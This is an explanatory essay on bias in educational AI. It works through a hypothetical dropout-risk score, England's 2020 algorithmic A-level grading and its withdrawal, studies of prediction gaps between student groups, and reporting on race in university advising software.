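# Bias and Value Assumptions in Educational AI

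## Educational AI systems and the meanings of bias

Educational AI is software that sorts, scores, teaches or writes for schools and universities by applying patterns from earlier examples. These examples are called training data, and include former students' files, essays marked by human raters, and millions of answers from a practice website. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from a great deal of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Concern about bias in education is older than this software. In their research review *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, Baker and Hawn point out that many of today's formal definitions of fairness have precedents in efforts to reduce bias in standardised tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

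Gallup found that 59% of US school educators used AI tools last year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Stanford's AI Index reports that four in five US students use AI for schoolwork and that half of schools have no policy on it (Constantin, 2026, *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*).

### What the systems decide

Risk prediction estimates how likely a student is to fail a course or leave without a qualification, and the resulting risk score usually goes to a counsellor or administrator. Automated grading assigns a mark to an essay or a spoken answer. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) describes this as predicting the mark a human grader would give, which is not the same as measuring the quality of the work.

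Adaptive tutoring programs estimate what a student already knows. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) list what depends on that estimate: which skills the student practises, when practice stops, and what the teacher's dashboard shows as mastered. Some programs skip a module without telling the student. Conversational tutors, which run on large language models, also determine how a step is explained and how much of the answer is revealed.

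Lesson generators draft worksheets, reading passages and quizzes, so they make a first selection of what a class will see. Stanford's SCALE Initiative, in *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using MagicSchool*, studied about 87,000 US educators among the most active 5% of users on a single such platform. Exam-monitoring software tracks test-takers by webcam or keystrokes and flags some behaviour as suspicious, which in practice determines who has to explain themselves afterwards.

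### One student's record, step by step

In a hypothetical US school district, a fourteen-year-old named Rosa has finished her first term of ninth grade. Her file shows nine absences, a grade average of 2.3 out of 4, one suspension, two changes of school and eligibility for free lunch. The district wants to identify early which ninth-graders may not graduate.

Nobody knows Rosa's future, so the system has to learn from students who have already left school. The district pulls the files of 10,000 students who started ninth grade between five and ten years ago, and this choice determines whose histories the system uses to make predictions about her. Students who moved away have no recorded outcome and are dropped from the data, which may therefore underrepresent students like Rosa, who has moved twice. The suspensions in the files record what a teacher saw and decided to report. If teachers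 reported some children for behaviour they ignored in others, the reported children will wrongly appear to have behaved worse.

Then the builders pick a target, the recorded outcome the system will learn to predict. They choose graduation within four years because the state already collects that data. A student who needs a fifth year after an illness gets the same label as one who left at sixteen. Kizilcec and Lee consider this choice especially influential, since the target alone defines what the algorithm optimises for. In their example of college admissions, a builder who uses grade average as the measure of success ignores the other ways a student can do well at college and inherits whatever prejudice the graders had.

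The predictors are the information the system uses as input. Including absences and grades causes little argument, but whether to include ethnicity is a harder question. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021) asks whether it is fair to label a Black first-year student at risk because Black students in earlier cohorts dropped out more often. Even if the system leaves out ethnicity, a postcode or a home language can act as a proxy and carry much of the same information. Predictors that look purely academic can also act as proxies. For example, using grades in Advanced Placement courses, the college-level classes in US high schools, counts against students whose schools offer none.

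Fitting the model requires an optimisation goal, the quantity the software makes as small or as large as possible. Here it is the number of wrong predictions across all past students. Small groups have little effect on this total. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 past students were recent immigrants. If the error rate among them rises by ten percentage points, the model makes five more mistakes, but the total stays the same if it makes five fewer among the other 950. The goal also treats every mistake as equally harmful. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) identifies this assumption in the standard ways of evaluating predictive models.

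Rosa's risk score is 34%. The system flags her as "at risk" if the threshold is 30% but not if it is 40%, and somebody has to choose the threshold. This district chooses 30% because it has enough counsellors for about a quarter of the year group, so Rosa is flagged more because of staffing than because of anything in her file.

Finally, a counsellor sees Rosa's name and might arrange tutoring, ring her mother, move her to an easier maths class, or do nothing. Mitchell and colleagues observe that formal fairness tests can show that a school distributes such actions evenly without showing whether any of them is acceptable. How the school responds to a warning also seems to account for much of the difference between systems that help and systems that don't. A correct warning does little for Rosa if the counsellor has no tutoring hours to give. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in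 Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University, which raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, with Wisconsin's school early-warning system, for which an observational study suggested weak or no effects.

Other systems involve similar choices but have different targets. The target in Rosa's case is graduation, whereas an essay scorer's target is a rater's mark. Developers of conversational tutors typically adjust a language model towards replies that people or other software rate highly, so the raters' standard for a good reply serves as the target.

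### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose 20 of the 100 students in Rosa's year group will not graduate on time. With the threshold at 30%, the results look like this.

| | Will not graduate on time | Will graduate on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 11 (false positives) | 25 |
| Not flagged | 6 (false negatives) | 69 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A false positive is a student the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is one it should have flagged but didn't. The system is right about 83 students out of 100, but even a system that flagged nobody would be right about 80.

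Raising the threshold to 40% shrinks the list to 14 students, 10 of whom will not graduate on time. False positives fall from 11 to 4, false negatives rise from 6 to 10, and overall accuracy rises to 86%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to students who are flagged. In their update of the review for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee point out that if a dropout model misses more at-risk students in a disadvantaged group, those students go without help they need, and if it wrongly flags more students in that group, they sit through interventions that at best waste their time. A wrong flag could do more harm than that if it moved a capable student out of algebra.

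The table can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the 100 students come from two neighbourhoods, Hillside and Riverside, with 50 students each and 10 in each who will not graduate on time. The system could find 9 of the 10 in Hillside and only 5 of the 10 in Riverside, and every number in the table would stay the same. The false negative rate would be 10% in Hillside and 50% in Riverside. There are several formal criteria for judging such gaps, and they can conflict.

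### Three things people call bias

Writers on educational AI use the word "bias" loosely. Baker and Hawn cite a survey of 146 papers on language technology whose authors often failed to explain how a system was biased or what harm followed. Bias can mean a systematic error, an unjust difference between groups, or a contestable value assumption. A value assumption is a judgement about what is good or who matters that is built into a system's data, target, goal or defaults. These three meanings need separating because each can occur without the other two.

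In statistics, bias means systematic error. For example, a scanner might read every total on a 20-question addition quiz one point low, so that a 15 becomes a 14, and do so for all 50 Hillside children and all 50 Riverside children. Everyone agrees that the children should learn to add and that the quiz tests addition, so recalibrating the scanner fully corrects the bias.

A difference between groups can be unjust even when software measures it correctly. Suppose a reading check correctly identifies every child who cannot yet read a simple passage, 10 of the 50 in Hillside and 25 of the 50 in Riverside. The software gives those children catch-up lessons, and everyone agrees that they should learn to read. But half of Riverside's children are behind because the district left them without a reading teacher for a year. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias, in which the data accurately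 describe an objectionable state of affairs. They distinguish it from statistical bias, in which the data misdescribe the world. The difference here is unjust because of its cause. If the Riverside children were behind simply because they were a year younger, the same numbers would not be objectionable.

Education researchers have mostly looked for a narrower kind of bias, in which a system performs worse for one group than for another, and Baker and Hawn adopt this as their working definition. In a recent example, Dang and colleagues trained four kinds of model used in adaptive tutors on 15.9 million maths answers from 118,971 students on the platform Eedi, then measured how well each model distinguished questions students would get right from those they would get wrong. On the usual scale, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, all four scored 1.8 to 2.3 points lower for pupils eligible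 for free school meals or related funding. The most accurate model had the largest gap. Gender made little or no difference on Eedi, but on data from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, the same kinds of model predicted women's results less well than men's. The gaps are small, and the researchers did not test whether they led to any pupil getting the wrong practice. The results do suggest that finding no gap on one platform is weak evidence that there will be none on another.

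The value assumption is easiest to see in a system with no faults of the other two kinds. Imagine software that exactly predicts every student's scores on next spring's reading and maths tests. A school uses it to choose between two timetables. One would raise scores by 4 points but take two hours a week from history and art. The other would raise them by 3 points and leave those subjects alone. Hillside and Riverside gain equally under both. The software ranks the 4-point timetable first, which assumes that test scores are what schooling is for. A parent who thinks two hours of history and art are worth more than one test point will reject that ranking, and no further data would show that parent to be mistaken.

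The assumption belongs partly to the state, which holds schools to test results with or without software. But a head teacher under the same pressure can still decide that 3 points is enough, whereas a ranking by predicted score gives history and art zero weight because the calculation doesn't include them. Some authors prefer to keep the word "bias" for statistical error and use "unfairness" or "discrimination" for the rest. The label matters less than the remedy, and better data will not change a goal that people reject.

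*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) goes further, arguing that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, partly because it continues an old habit of stigmatising "the dropout". This seems too strong as a general claim, since data-driven advising helped more students graduate in the Georgia State trial. It is still a fair warning against using accuracy to defend these systems.

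### Which students researchers have studied

Most of the studies that Baker and Hawn found compare students by race or ethnicity, gender, or nationality. Baker and colleagues report that in the United States, algorithms were typically less effective for Black and Hispanic students, and that four of five studies of socio-economic status found them less effective for poorer students. Some studies found algorithms less effective for female students, and others found them less effective for male students. Many more recent US studies of race found smaller effects than earlier ones, perhaps because researchers once left small results unpublished or because they now study a broader range of settings.

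There is little evidence beyond those categories. Baker and Hawn found no studies of non-binary or transgender students and none of dialect. The one study they found that covered Indigenous students had 44 of them in a sample of more than 14,000, too few for a stable result. The OECD update also found no research on religion, age, sexual orientation, the children of migrant workers or any specific disability except speech impairment. Disability gets little attention in research on algorithms in general, where *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) counts only 8 papers on discrimination against disabled people. Dang and colleagues have since tested for gaps by age and disability and found no significant disability gap at the Open University, though that result is based on 327 disabled students in the test data, all under a single label. Broad labels are a wider problem, and Baker and Hawn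 ask why researchers treat Japanese-Americans and Cambodian-Americans as one group.

Nearly all the studies in their review had authors working in the United States. The imbalance extends beyond education. *Whose fairness?* (2026), an analysis of 692 publications on AI bias, finds the United States ahead in every area it covers. Researchers also tend to study the traits that schools already record, and privacy rules can discourage them from collecting others. In the Netherlands, a government agency assigned risk scores to college students nationwide from 2012 to 2023. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Proroković, Persson and Snoek, 2025) tests a method of auditing those scores without data on students' backgrounds. The method detected a disparity, already known from other work, between students with a non-European migration background and other students.

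## Using a school's past results to grade present students: England in 2020

Rosa's risk score is 34% because roughly a third of earlier students with files like hers did not graduate on time. Any prediction from past cases involves placing a person in a group and treating the group's outcomes as information about that person. This is reasonable when a district wants to know how many tutors to hire, but harder to defend when the prediction becomes the student's own grade, as it did in England in August 2020.

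Students in England take A levels at about 18, usually in three subjects, and universities make offers that depend on particular grades. The grades, from highest to lowest, are A*, A, B, C, D, E and U (ungraded). In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed a way to calculate grades without them.

Ofqual's method was a statistical formula whose terms were all chosen by people, not a machine-learning model that finds patterns in data. But it had the same parts as the system that scored Rosa. The training data were results from 2017 to 2019, the target was the grade each student would most likely have got in the exam, and the student's school was a predictor. A machine-learning model that takes school or postcode as input can also let a school's past results affect a student's score, though rarely through a formula that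 anyone can read. Ofqual published its formula, so readers can trace one student's grade through it.

### How the formula worked

For every subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade each student would probably have achieved and a rank order of the students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why it wanted both. In earlier research, about half of teachers' estimated grades were correct, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Teachers were better at ranking students, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between their estimates and the actual grades. For most students, therefore, the formula used the rank order and ignored the teachers' grades.

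The calculation began with the grades that the school's students had achieved in that subject over the previous three years. The next step adjusted this record for the strength of the present class, using results in GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. The boards sorted students nationally into ten bands by average GCSE result and worked out how each band had gone on to do at A level. In Ofqual's illustrative table, 78.6% of the top band got an A or A* in the subject, against 1.1% of the bottom band. Applying these national rates to the school's earlier students gave one prediction, and applying them to the present class gave another. The difference between the two was the adjustment:

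Pₖⱼ = (1 − rⱼ)cₖⱼ + rⱼ(cₖⱼ + qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

which simplifies to

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ(qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

- k is a grade and j is a school.
- Pₖⱼ is the predicted share of this year's class at the school with grade k or higher.
- cₖⱼ is the share of the school's earlier students in the subject who got grade k or higher.
- qₖⱼ is the share of this year's class who would get grade k or higher if they did as well as students across the country with similar GCSE results.
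- pₖⱼ is the same national prediction for the school's earlier students.
- rⱼ is the proportion of students whose GCSE results the boards could find, either in the earlier years or in 2020, whichever was lower.

In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's earlier students got an A*. The shares predicted from national rates were 5.2% for those students and 6.5% for the present class, and r was 0.89. The predicted share of A* grades was therefore 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%. In a class of 35 that is 2.8 students, so the three students its teachers ranked highest got a provisional A*, the next five got an A, and so on. Ofqual then moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's results into line with a national prediction, which could change the grades of students close to a boundary.

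### A strong student at a school with no recent top grades

Suppose Leah is one of 20 chemistry students at a school called Eastfield. Her GCSE results put her in the top national band, her teachers rank her first, and they expect her to get an A*. Over the previous three years, Eastfield entered 60 students for chemistry. None got an A or A*, 12 got a B, 24 a C, 15 a D and 9 an E. Each year's class had one student with GCSEs as good as Leah's, but the school had no specialist chemistry teacher at the time.

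The boards have GCSE results for everyone, so r is 1. The present class has much the same GCSE results as the earlier ones, so q equals p and the adjustment is zero. The formula therefore gives this year's class the old distribution: 4 Bs, 8 Cs, 5 Ds and 3 Es. Leah gets a B because she is first in the rank order. Leaving aside the national boundary step, she could not have received a higher grade, however well she did in chemistry.

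Leah's prospects improve a little if the earlier classes had nobody like her. If each had, in her place, a student from the fifth band, where 6.7% got an A or A*, Leah raises the predicted share of A and A* grades in her class of 20 by (78.6 − 6.7) / 20, or 3.6 percentage points. That is 0.7 of a student, which rounds up to one A. The same calculation for A* gives 0.4 of a student, which rounds down to none. The A goes to whoever the teachers ranked first, so if they had ranked a classmate above Leah, that classmate would get the A that Leah's GCSE results had produced.

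The arithmetic could be just as crude at the bottom of the class. FFT Education Datalab (2020), a research group that analyses English school data, described a real school with 27 students in one subject, where nobody had got a U in the previous three years. The present students apparently had weaker GCSE results than their predecessors, and the formula predicted that 2.3% of them would get a U. One student got a U, even though 2.3% of 27 is less than one student.

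### The exemption for small classes

A school's past results are a poor guide to the grades of a class of three, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of students entered in 2020 and the number in earlier years, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. If the result was 5 or less, students got the grades their teachers had given them. If it was above 15, only the formula was used. In between, Ofqual combined the teachers' grades and the formula on a sliding scale, with equal weight at 10.

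The statistical reason for the exemption was sound, but it let students in small classes keep grades that Ofqual expected to be generous. Ofqual considered offsetting this by lowering everyone else's grades, but decided against it because that would have disadvantaged students in large classes. The exemption therefore didn't directly lower anyone's grade, but it gave some students an advantage over others competing for the same university places.

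These classes were more common in private schools, where FFT Education Datalab (2020) estimated that about one in ten A-level entries were in subjects with five or fewer students. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* later gave actual figures, from which the last column below is calculated. The other columns show the percentage of grades at A or A*, and the percentage of teachers' grades that the formula lowered.

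| Type of school | A or A*, 2019 | A or A*, formula | A or A*, final | Teachers' grades lowered | Entries in exempt classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.3 | 48.7 | 60.4 | 33.8 | 8.3 |
| Grammar (selective state) | 36.0 | 37.3 | 48.7 | 39.1 | 1.9 |
| Academy | 23.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 | 39.7 | 4.4 |
| Comprehensive | 19.5 | 22.1 | 32.7 | 41.2 | 5.4 |
| Sixth-form college | 21.9 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 39.8 | 0.6 |
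| Further education college | 12.3 | 13.7 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 5.9 |

Under the formula, the share of top grades rose by 5.4 percentage points at private schools and by 0.2 at sixth-form colleges, which teach large classes. Some commentators replied that private schools had only gained in proportion to the top grades they already had. That could explain why they gained more than comprehensives, whose rise of 2.7 points was proportionally slightly larger, but it doesn't explain why sixth-form colleges, which started from a higher base than comprehensives, gained almost nothing.

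FFT Education Datalab's working hypothesis was that class size explained most of the private schools' gain, and this seems broadly right. However, the full exemption alone cannot explain the gain. Teachers' grades at private schools were about 17 percentage points above the 2019 results at A and A*. If teachers were equally generous in small classes, exempting 8.3% of entries would add about 1.4 points. The sliding scale, which covered many more students, would have to account for much of the rest. Changes in who took which subjects may also have contributed.

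### Lowered grades and the withdrawal

The formula lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades that teachers had submitted, or about 281,000. It left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, and 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. Because most students take several subjects, the share of students who had a grade lowered was much higher than 39%. *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a later study for Ofqual by Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, found that 68% of students received at least one grade below the one their teachers had submitted, and 10.3% were at least three grades down in total.

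The evidence on social background is less clear than that on school type. In the 30 subjects that Ofqual analysed for results day, the share of grades at A or A* among students eligible for free school meals fell from 18.1% in 2019 to 18.0% in 2020, while among other students it rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. The gap was 6.7 points in 2018, 6.1 in 2019 and 7.1 in 2020. Ofqual considered the results very similar to those of earlier years. The eligible students' GCSE results had also fallen slightly, which could explain some of the change.

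Students received their calculated grades on 13 August. Protests followed, and on 17 August Ofqual told the exam boards to give each student the higher of the calculated grade and the teachers' grade. For 97.8% of entries, this was the teachers' grade. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used methods broadly similar to England's. All four regulators abandoned their methods because of what the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes publication of OSR review* calls "significant inconsistencies" in the results.

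The withdrawal did not remove the private schools' lead. Their share of top grades ended 17.1 percentage points above 2019, compared with 13.2 at comprehensives. Ofqual explains that private schools have more students near the top grade boundaries, so generous grading lifts more of them into the top grades. At grade C and above, further education colleges gained 16.3 points and private schools 8.6.

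### The regulator's case

Ofqual argued that an A should stand for the same standard everywhere, because universities and employers use grades to compare people from different schools and years. This is a value assumption, though a widely shared one. Ministers had also instructed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years.

The next premise is that teachers' grades alone would have broken this comparability. There is strong evidence that teachers were generous overall. Their grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year, and nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would perform on a good day. After the withdrawal, the share of grades at A or A* was 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019.

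Ofqual also argued that some schools had been more generous than others, which would be unfair to students with strict teachers. This claim is harder to confirm. Noden and colleagues found that differences between schools accounted for more than 30% of the variation in students' chances of losing three or more grades. But a large gap between the teachers' grades and the formula's grades at a school could mean either that the teachers were generous or that the school had improved. They point out that nobody can know which grade was closer to what a given student would have achieved.

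Ofqual tested the formula's accuracy on 2019, when the real results were known. In 51 of 55 subjects, it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their actual result, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entrants. Ofqual compares this with the ordinary inconsistency of exam marking. But the test assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly, and "within one grade" is a loose standard when one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. Without exams in 2020, nobody could check the rankings. In *A level results 2020 analysis* (2020), the Education Policy Institute expected some disadvantaged students to lose out because of bias in the rankings. The research that Ofqual reviewed was mixed. Teachers tended to overpredict for disadvantaged students in general, but less so for those with high attainment.

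The last premise is that the method did not systematically disadvantage any group. Barnaby Lenon disagreed at the time, writing in *A-level Results 2020* (Lenon, 2020) that disadvantaged pupils had suffered most because they had weaker GCSE results and more often attended schools with weak records. Ofqual's fuller equalities analysis, published that December, compared 2020 with the two previous years and found that the grades had neither created nor widened gaps between groups of students. Noden and colleagues then examined who had lost three or more grades. Before they allowed for which school students attended, the odds of such a loss were 9% higher for students from the most deprived fifth of areas than for those from the middle fifth, and 20% higher for Black students than for white students. After they allowed for the school, these differences shrank to 2% and 4%, too small to distinguish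 from chance. Small differences remained for women and for Asian students.

These results suggest that the formula treated students at the same school much alike, whatever their background, which is a narrower claim than the one Ofqual needed. Lenon complained that the formula treated schools differently, but an analysis that controls for the school removes that effect. The study also left out every student with a class of 15 or fewer, so it doesn't cover the exemption that helped private schools. The December analysis used earlier years as its standard of fairness. A formula built to reproduce a school's past results will tend to pass such a test, even if those results reflected years of poor teaching or came from faulty records.

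### The case for judging a student's own work

Ofqual's critics hold that an A in chemistry means the student has shown a certain command of chemistry, so it should rest on the student's own work. Ofqual accepted much of this view. It wrote that students must be rewarded for their ability in the subject being assessed. It also rejected models that would predict each student's grade from that student's GCSE results, partly because overriding teachers' rankings with historical data might be "akin to profiling".

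The critics' second premise is factual, and the published method is enough to establish it. Outside the small classes, the formula set how many of each grade a class would get without using anyone's A-level work. A student's work could affect her rank in the class but not the number of top grades available, so two students could do equally good work and get different grades because of what other people had done at their schools in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Students at improving schools faced the same problem, because Ofqual chose not to project trends forward. Only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. That is a good reason not to predict improvement in general, but it doesn't help a student whose school had improved.

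The critics must also hold that accuracy across the whole group does not excuse this. Imagine 100 schools with Eastfield's record, and suppose that the top-ranked chemistry student would have got an A in the exam at 5 of them and a B at the other 95. Giving all 100 students a B is right 95 times. If the school's record and GCSE results cannot distinguish the five from the rest, no formula limited to that information will be right more often. But all the errors fall on students who would have outperformed their school's history, and the 95 correct grades do not help them. Whether grading should minimise total errors or give each student the grade they deserve is a question about values, which none of the later analyses could settle.

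Ofqual pointed out that there were no exam scripts, that the boards had not moderated any coursework, and that a teacher's grade also depends on how generous the teacher is, which the student can't control. Students who thought their grade was wrong could also sit an exam in the autumn, though for many that was too late for a university place that year. So nobody could fully meet the critics' standard in August 2020. Ofqual's reply is a good argument for checking teachers' grades against a school's record, but a much weaker one for letting that record rule out an A before anyone has considered the student's work. The critics seem right on this point.

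## Unequal, mismeasured and missing students in historical records

Eastfield's chemistry results were accurate, but the formula still used them to rule out an A for Leah. Other school records can mislead because a teacher's prejudice shaped the grades, because they include very few students of some kind, or because they omit whatever determined how a student did. People tend to call all of these problems "biased data" and suggest collecting more, which helps with only some of them.

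### What more data can and cannot repair

Suppose 30% of a college's low-income students leave in their first year, against 15% of its other students, and most of the difference comes from students who run out of money. The records are accurate, and a model trained on them will correctly give next year's low-income students higher risk scores. Another 10,000 records would only make the estimate of the gap more precise. If the college then starts paying emergency grants and the gap closes, the model will overstate the risk for low-income students until new cohorts replace those who had no grants in its training data.

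Grades and discipline records can also reflect the bias of whoever judged the student. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, describe an early conference paper on predicting course grades. When two students had identical assignment grades and participation, adding an unnamed demographic variable helped the model predict which of them got the lower course grade. When asked at the conference, the researchers said the variable was race, and they took the result as evidence of better prediction. Baker and colleagues think the model had learned the instructors' bias. An exam that the model didn't include might explain some of the difference. But if instructors were marking some students down, training on more of their grades would make the model reproduce that bias more closely. Testing the model against those instructors' grades wouldn't reveal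 the bias, because the grades contain it too. The college would need a different measurement, such as marks from a second marker who can't see the students' names.

A target can also mislead without anyone being prejudiced. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college counts withdrawal, academic failure and transfer as "unsuccessful", so a student who moves on to a university gets the same label as one who fails every course. The college has also run early-warning tools for years, but the researchers had no record of who received help, so they couldn't distinguish students who succeeded because an adviser helped them from those who were never in trouble.

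Only 154 of those 168,550 students are in the category "Unknown Gender". About 38 of them would fall in the quarter of the records that the researchers set aside for testing. If a model makes wrong predictions for 20% of those 38, the margin of error on that figure is about 13 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for the whole test set. If each of Ontario's 24 public colleges had a similar number of such students, pooling their records would cut the margin to under 3 points. However, the category combines non-binary students, students who preferred not to answer and students whose gender nobody recorded, so the more precise figure would describe people with little in common. Copying the few existing records adds no information. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes an audit of dropout models in which oversampling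 minority groups failed to reduce bias and may have worsened it for some students.

School records may omit information needed to predict whether a student will graduate. For example, 200 students might have nine absences each. Half of them miss school to look after a relative, and 90% of these graduate. The other half have lost interest, and 50% of these graduate. If the school records only absences, the model gives all 200 a 70% chance of graduating, and adding 2,000 similar records would produce the same estimate. The school could distinguish the two groups by asking why students were absent.

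Some evidence suggests that gaps like this affect groups unequally. Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, found that community colleges' administrative data predicted Black students' success less well than White students', particularly for new students, and they think collecting more data could reduce the bias. Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, note that prediction models often leave out campus climate and family support. Collecting such information from students requires them to give up some privacy, and the answers may be patchy. The Ontario college had a record of whether a student was the first in their family to attend college for only 47% of students, which McConvey and colleagues judged too incomplete for comparing groups.

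### Predicting degrees in a national sample

The most detailed test of how such records affect different racial groups used a US government survey of 15,244 people who were in tenth grade in 2002. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) predicted which of the students who had attended a four-year college would hold a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. They used 27 common predictors, including grades, test scores, family background and features of the high school. Over 30 random splits of the data, they trained four standard kinds of model (decision tree, random forest, logistic regression and support vector machine) on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. The main results exclude students with missing answers.

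The four models were right about 77% of the time on average, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. The table gives percentages for the random forest, which combines many decision trees. The last row can be calculated from the others.

| | Asian | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree | 73 | 72 | 63 | 56 |
| Predicted to earn a degree | 89 | 84 | 61 | 60 |
| Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | 6 | 12 | 21 | 19 |
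| Non-graduates wrongly predicted to graduate | 73 | 65 | 28 | 33 |
| All predictions that were correct | 76 | 73 | 76 | 75 |

If a system is meant to flag students at risk, a student who graduates despite a prediction of failure is a false positive. Gándara and colleagues call the same student a false negative because they treat graduation as the positive outcome.

They conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. That is true of students who went on to graduate, but it doesn't seem to be true overall, since the last row shows little difference between the groups. The mistakes differ in direction. The model greatly overestimated how many Asian and White students would graduate, predicting degrees for 84% of White students when 72% earned one, and it erred in favor of Black and Hispanic students much less often. Its results for Black and Hispanic students also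 varied more from one random split to the next, as expected with fewer examples.

The researchers then tried four ways of reducing the gaps. Reweighting, which makes successful students from disadvantaged groups count for more in training, barely reduced them. Gándara and colleagues infer that the shortage of such students in the data is not a key source of the bias. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because reweighting gives more weight to the same few students without adding new ones. A second method altered predictors such as native language and family composition so that they carried less information about race. It reduced the gaps, most noticeably for Black students.

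Building a fairness requirement into the training worked best, though gaps remained on all four of the study's measures. Gándara and Anahideh later reported that methods of this type cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from about a fifth to about 2%. A model can get that result by predicting success for nearly every Hispanic student, so the figure means little without the share of non-graduates the model missed. The fourth method, which trains a second model to correct the first, narrowed the gaps in error rates but not the gap in predicted graduation. It also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while the other methods lowered it by a point or two. Fairness requirements don't normally make a model more accurate, so a gain that large may mean the original model was poor.

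### The same error in admission and in support

At the rates in the table, if 100 Black and 100 White students would all graduate, the model would wrongly predict that 19 of the Black students and 12 of the White students will fail. A college that admits only students predicted to graduate would reject these students. If it used the same predictions to offer tutoring, they would get help they didn't need to graduate.

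The effects are reversed among students who will not graduate. The model wrongly predicts success for 33 of every 100 Black students and 65 of every 100 White students in this group. An admissions office using these predictions would give them places, but a tutoring programme would pass them over, so White students would miss help they needed at nearly twice the rate of Black students. Gándara and colleagues accept that a biased model could direct more support to disadvantaged students, and Gándara and Anahideh add that it would also waste money and overlook some White and Asian students. The admissions example is more speculative because the survey data cover only people who had already got into a four-year college, and no college knows how the applicants it turned away would have done there.

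The direction of the error may also differ between colleges. In *Are algorithms biased in education?*, the published version of their community college study, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) examined one model that predicted course completion and another that predicted degree completion. They found that if colleges used either model to target support, its bias would reduce the number of Black students near the cut-off who received help. A college therefore can't assume that a biased model will err by offering too much help.

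### Race in university risk scores

In 2021 The Markup, a US news outlet that investigates technology, examined Navigate, EAB's advising software, which more than 500 institutions used. According to its reporter, Feathers, EAB trained its models on two to ten or more years of student outcomes from each client. The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) names Massachusetts Amherst, Wisconsin–Milwaukee, Houston and Texas A&M as the four universities whose data he obtained. The software rated Black students "high risk" at two to four times the rate of White students. Race was an explicit predictor at nearly all the institutions The Markup examined, and at several it was a "high impact predictor", one of the variables that most influenced the score.

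A difference in rates doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, because Black students may have left their courses more often. What advisers saw is the more serious finding. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) describes a function called Major Explorer, which showed them how a student's risk might fall if the student switched subjects. Advisers rarely learned how the software calculated the scores, and administrators at several universities didn't know that it used race. A Black student in engineering could therefore arrive at a first meeting with a high risk score, partly because of race, and a list of "less risky" subjects. Experts The Markup consulted expected this to push Black students out of science and mathematics. Their prediction is plausible, but a count of students who switched would be better evidence.

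An EAB executive replied that universities choose their own variables, and that the option to include race is meant to highlight disparities and prompt universities to act. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that some administrators didn't know race was in the model. Texas A&M removed the scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for models without race, while Houston made no changes.

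EAB has since renamed the scores. University of Central Florida's *Florida Sunshine Law Request* (2024), a public-records release, describes a "Predicted Support Level", meaning how much support a student would need to graduate on schedule in their current subject. In spring 2024 the level was "high" for 59% of the university's Black students and 50% of its White students. The gap between men (61%) and women (46%) was larger. The labels aren't comparable with those behind the 2021 figures, which look much worse. When half of White students have a label, no other group can have it at much more than double their rate. It is also unclear whether this university's model uses race.

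### What happens when race is removed

Iris Palmer, a policy researcher quoted by The Markup, doubted that removing race as a predictor would necessarily help, because an algorithm can infer it from the others. Suppose, for example, that a college has 100 past students from group A, 20% of whom dropped out, and 100 from group B, 40% of whom did. Within each group, the dropout rate was the same wherever students lived, but the two groups mostly lived in different places.

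| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Students from group A | 90 | 10 |
| Students from group B | 10 | 90 |
| Dropouts | 18 + 4 = 22 | 2 + 36 = 38 |
| Risk score from postcode alone | 22% | 38% |

A model that uses each student's group gives everyone in A a score of 20% and everyone in B a score of 40%. If the college deletes the group but keeps the postcode, the average score becomes 23.6% in A and 36.4% in B, so nearly two-thirds of the gap remains. With a threshold of 30%, the model still flags 90 of the 100 students in B, and it also flags the ten A students who live in the South, whose real risk is 20%.

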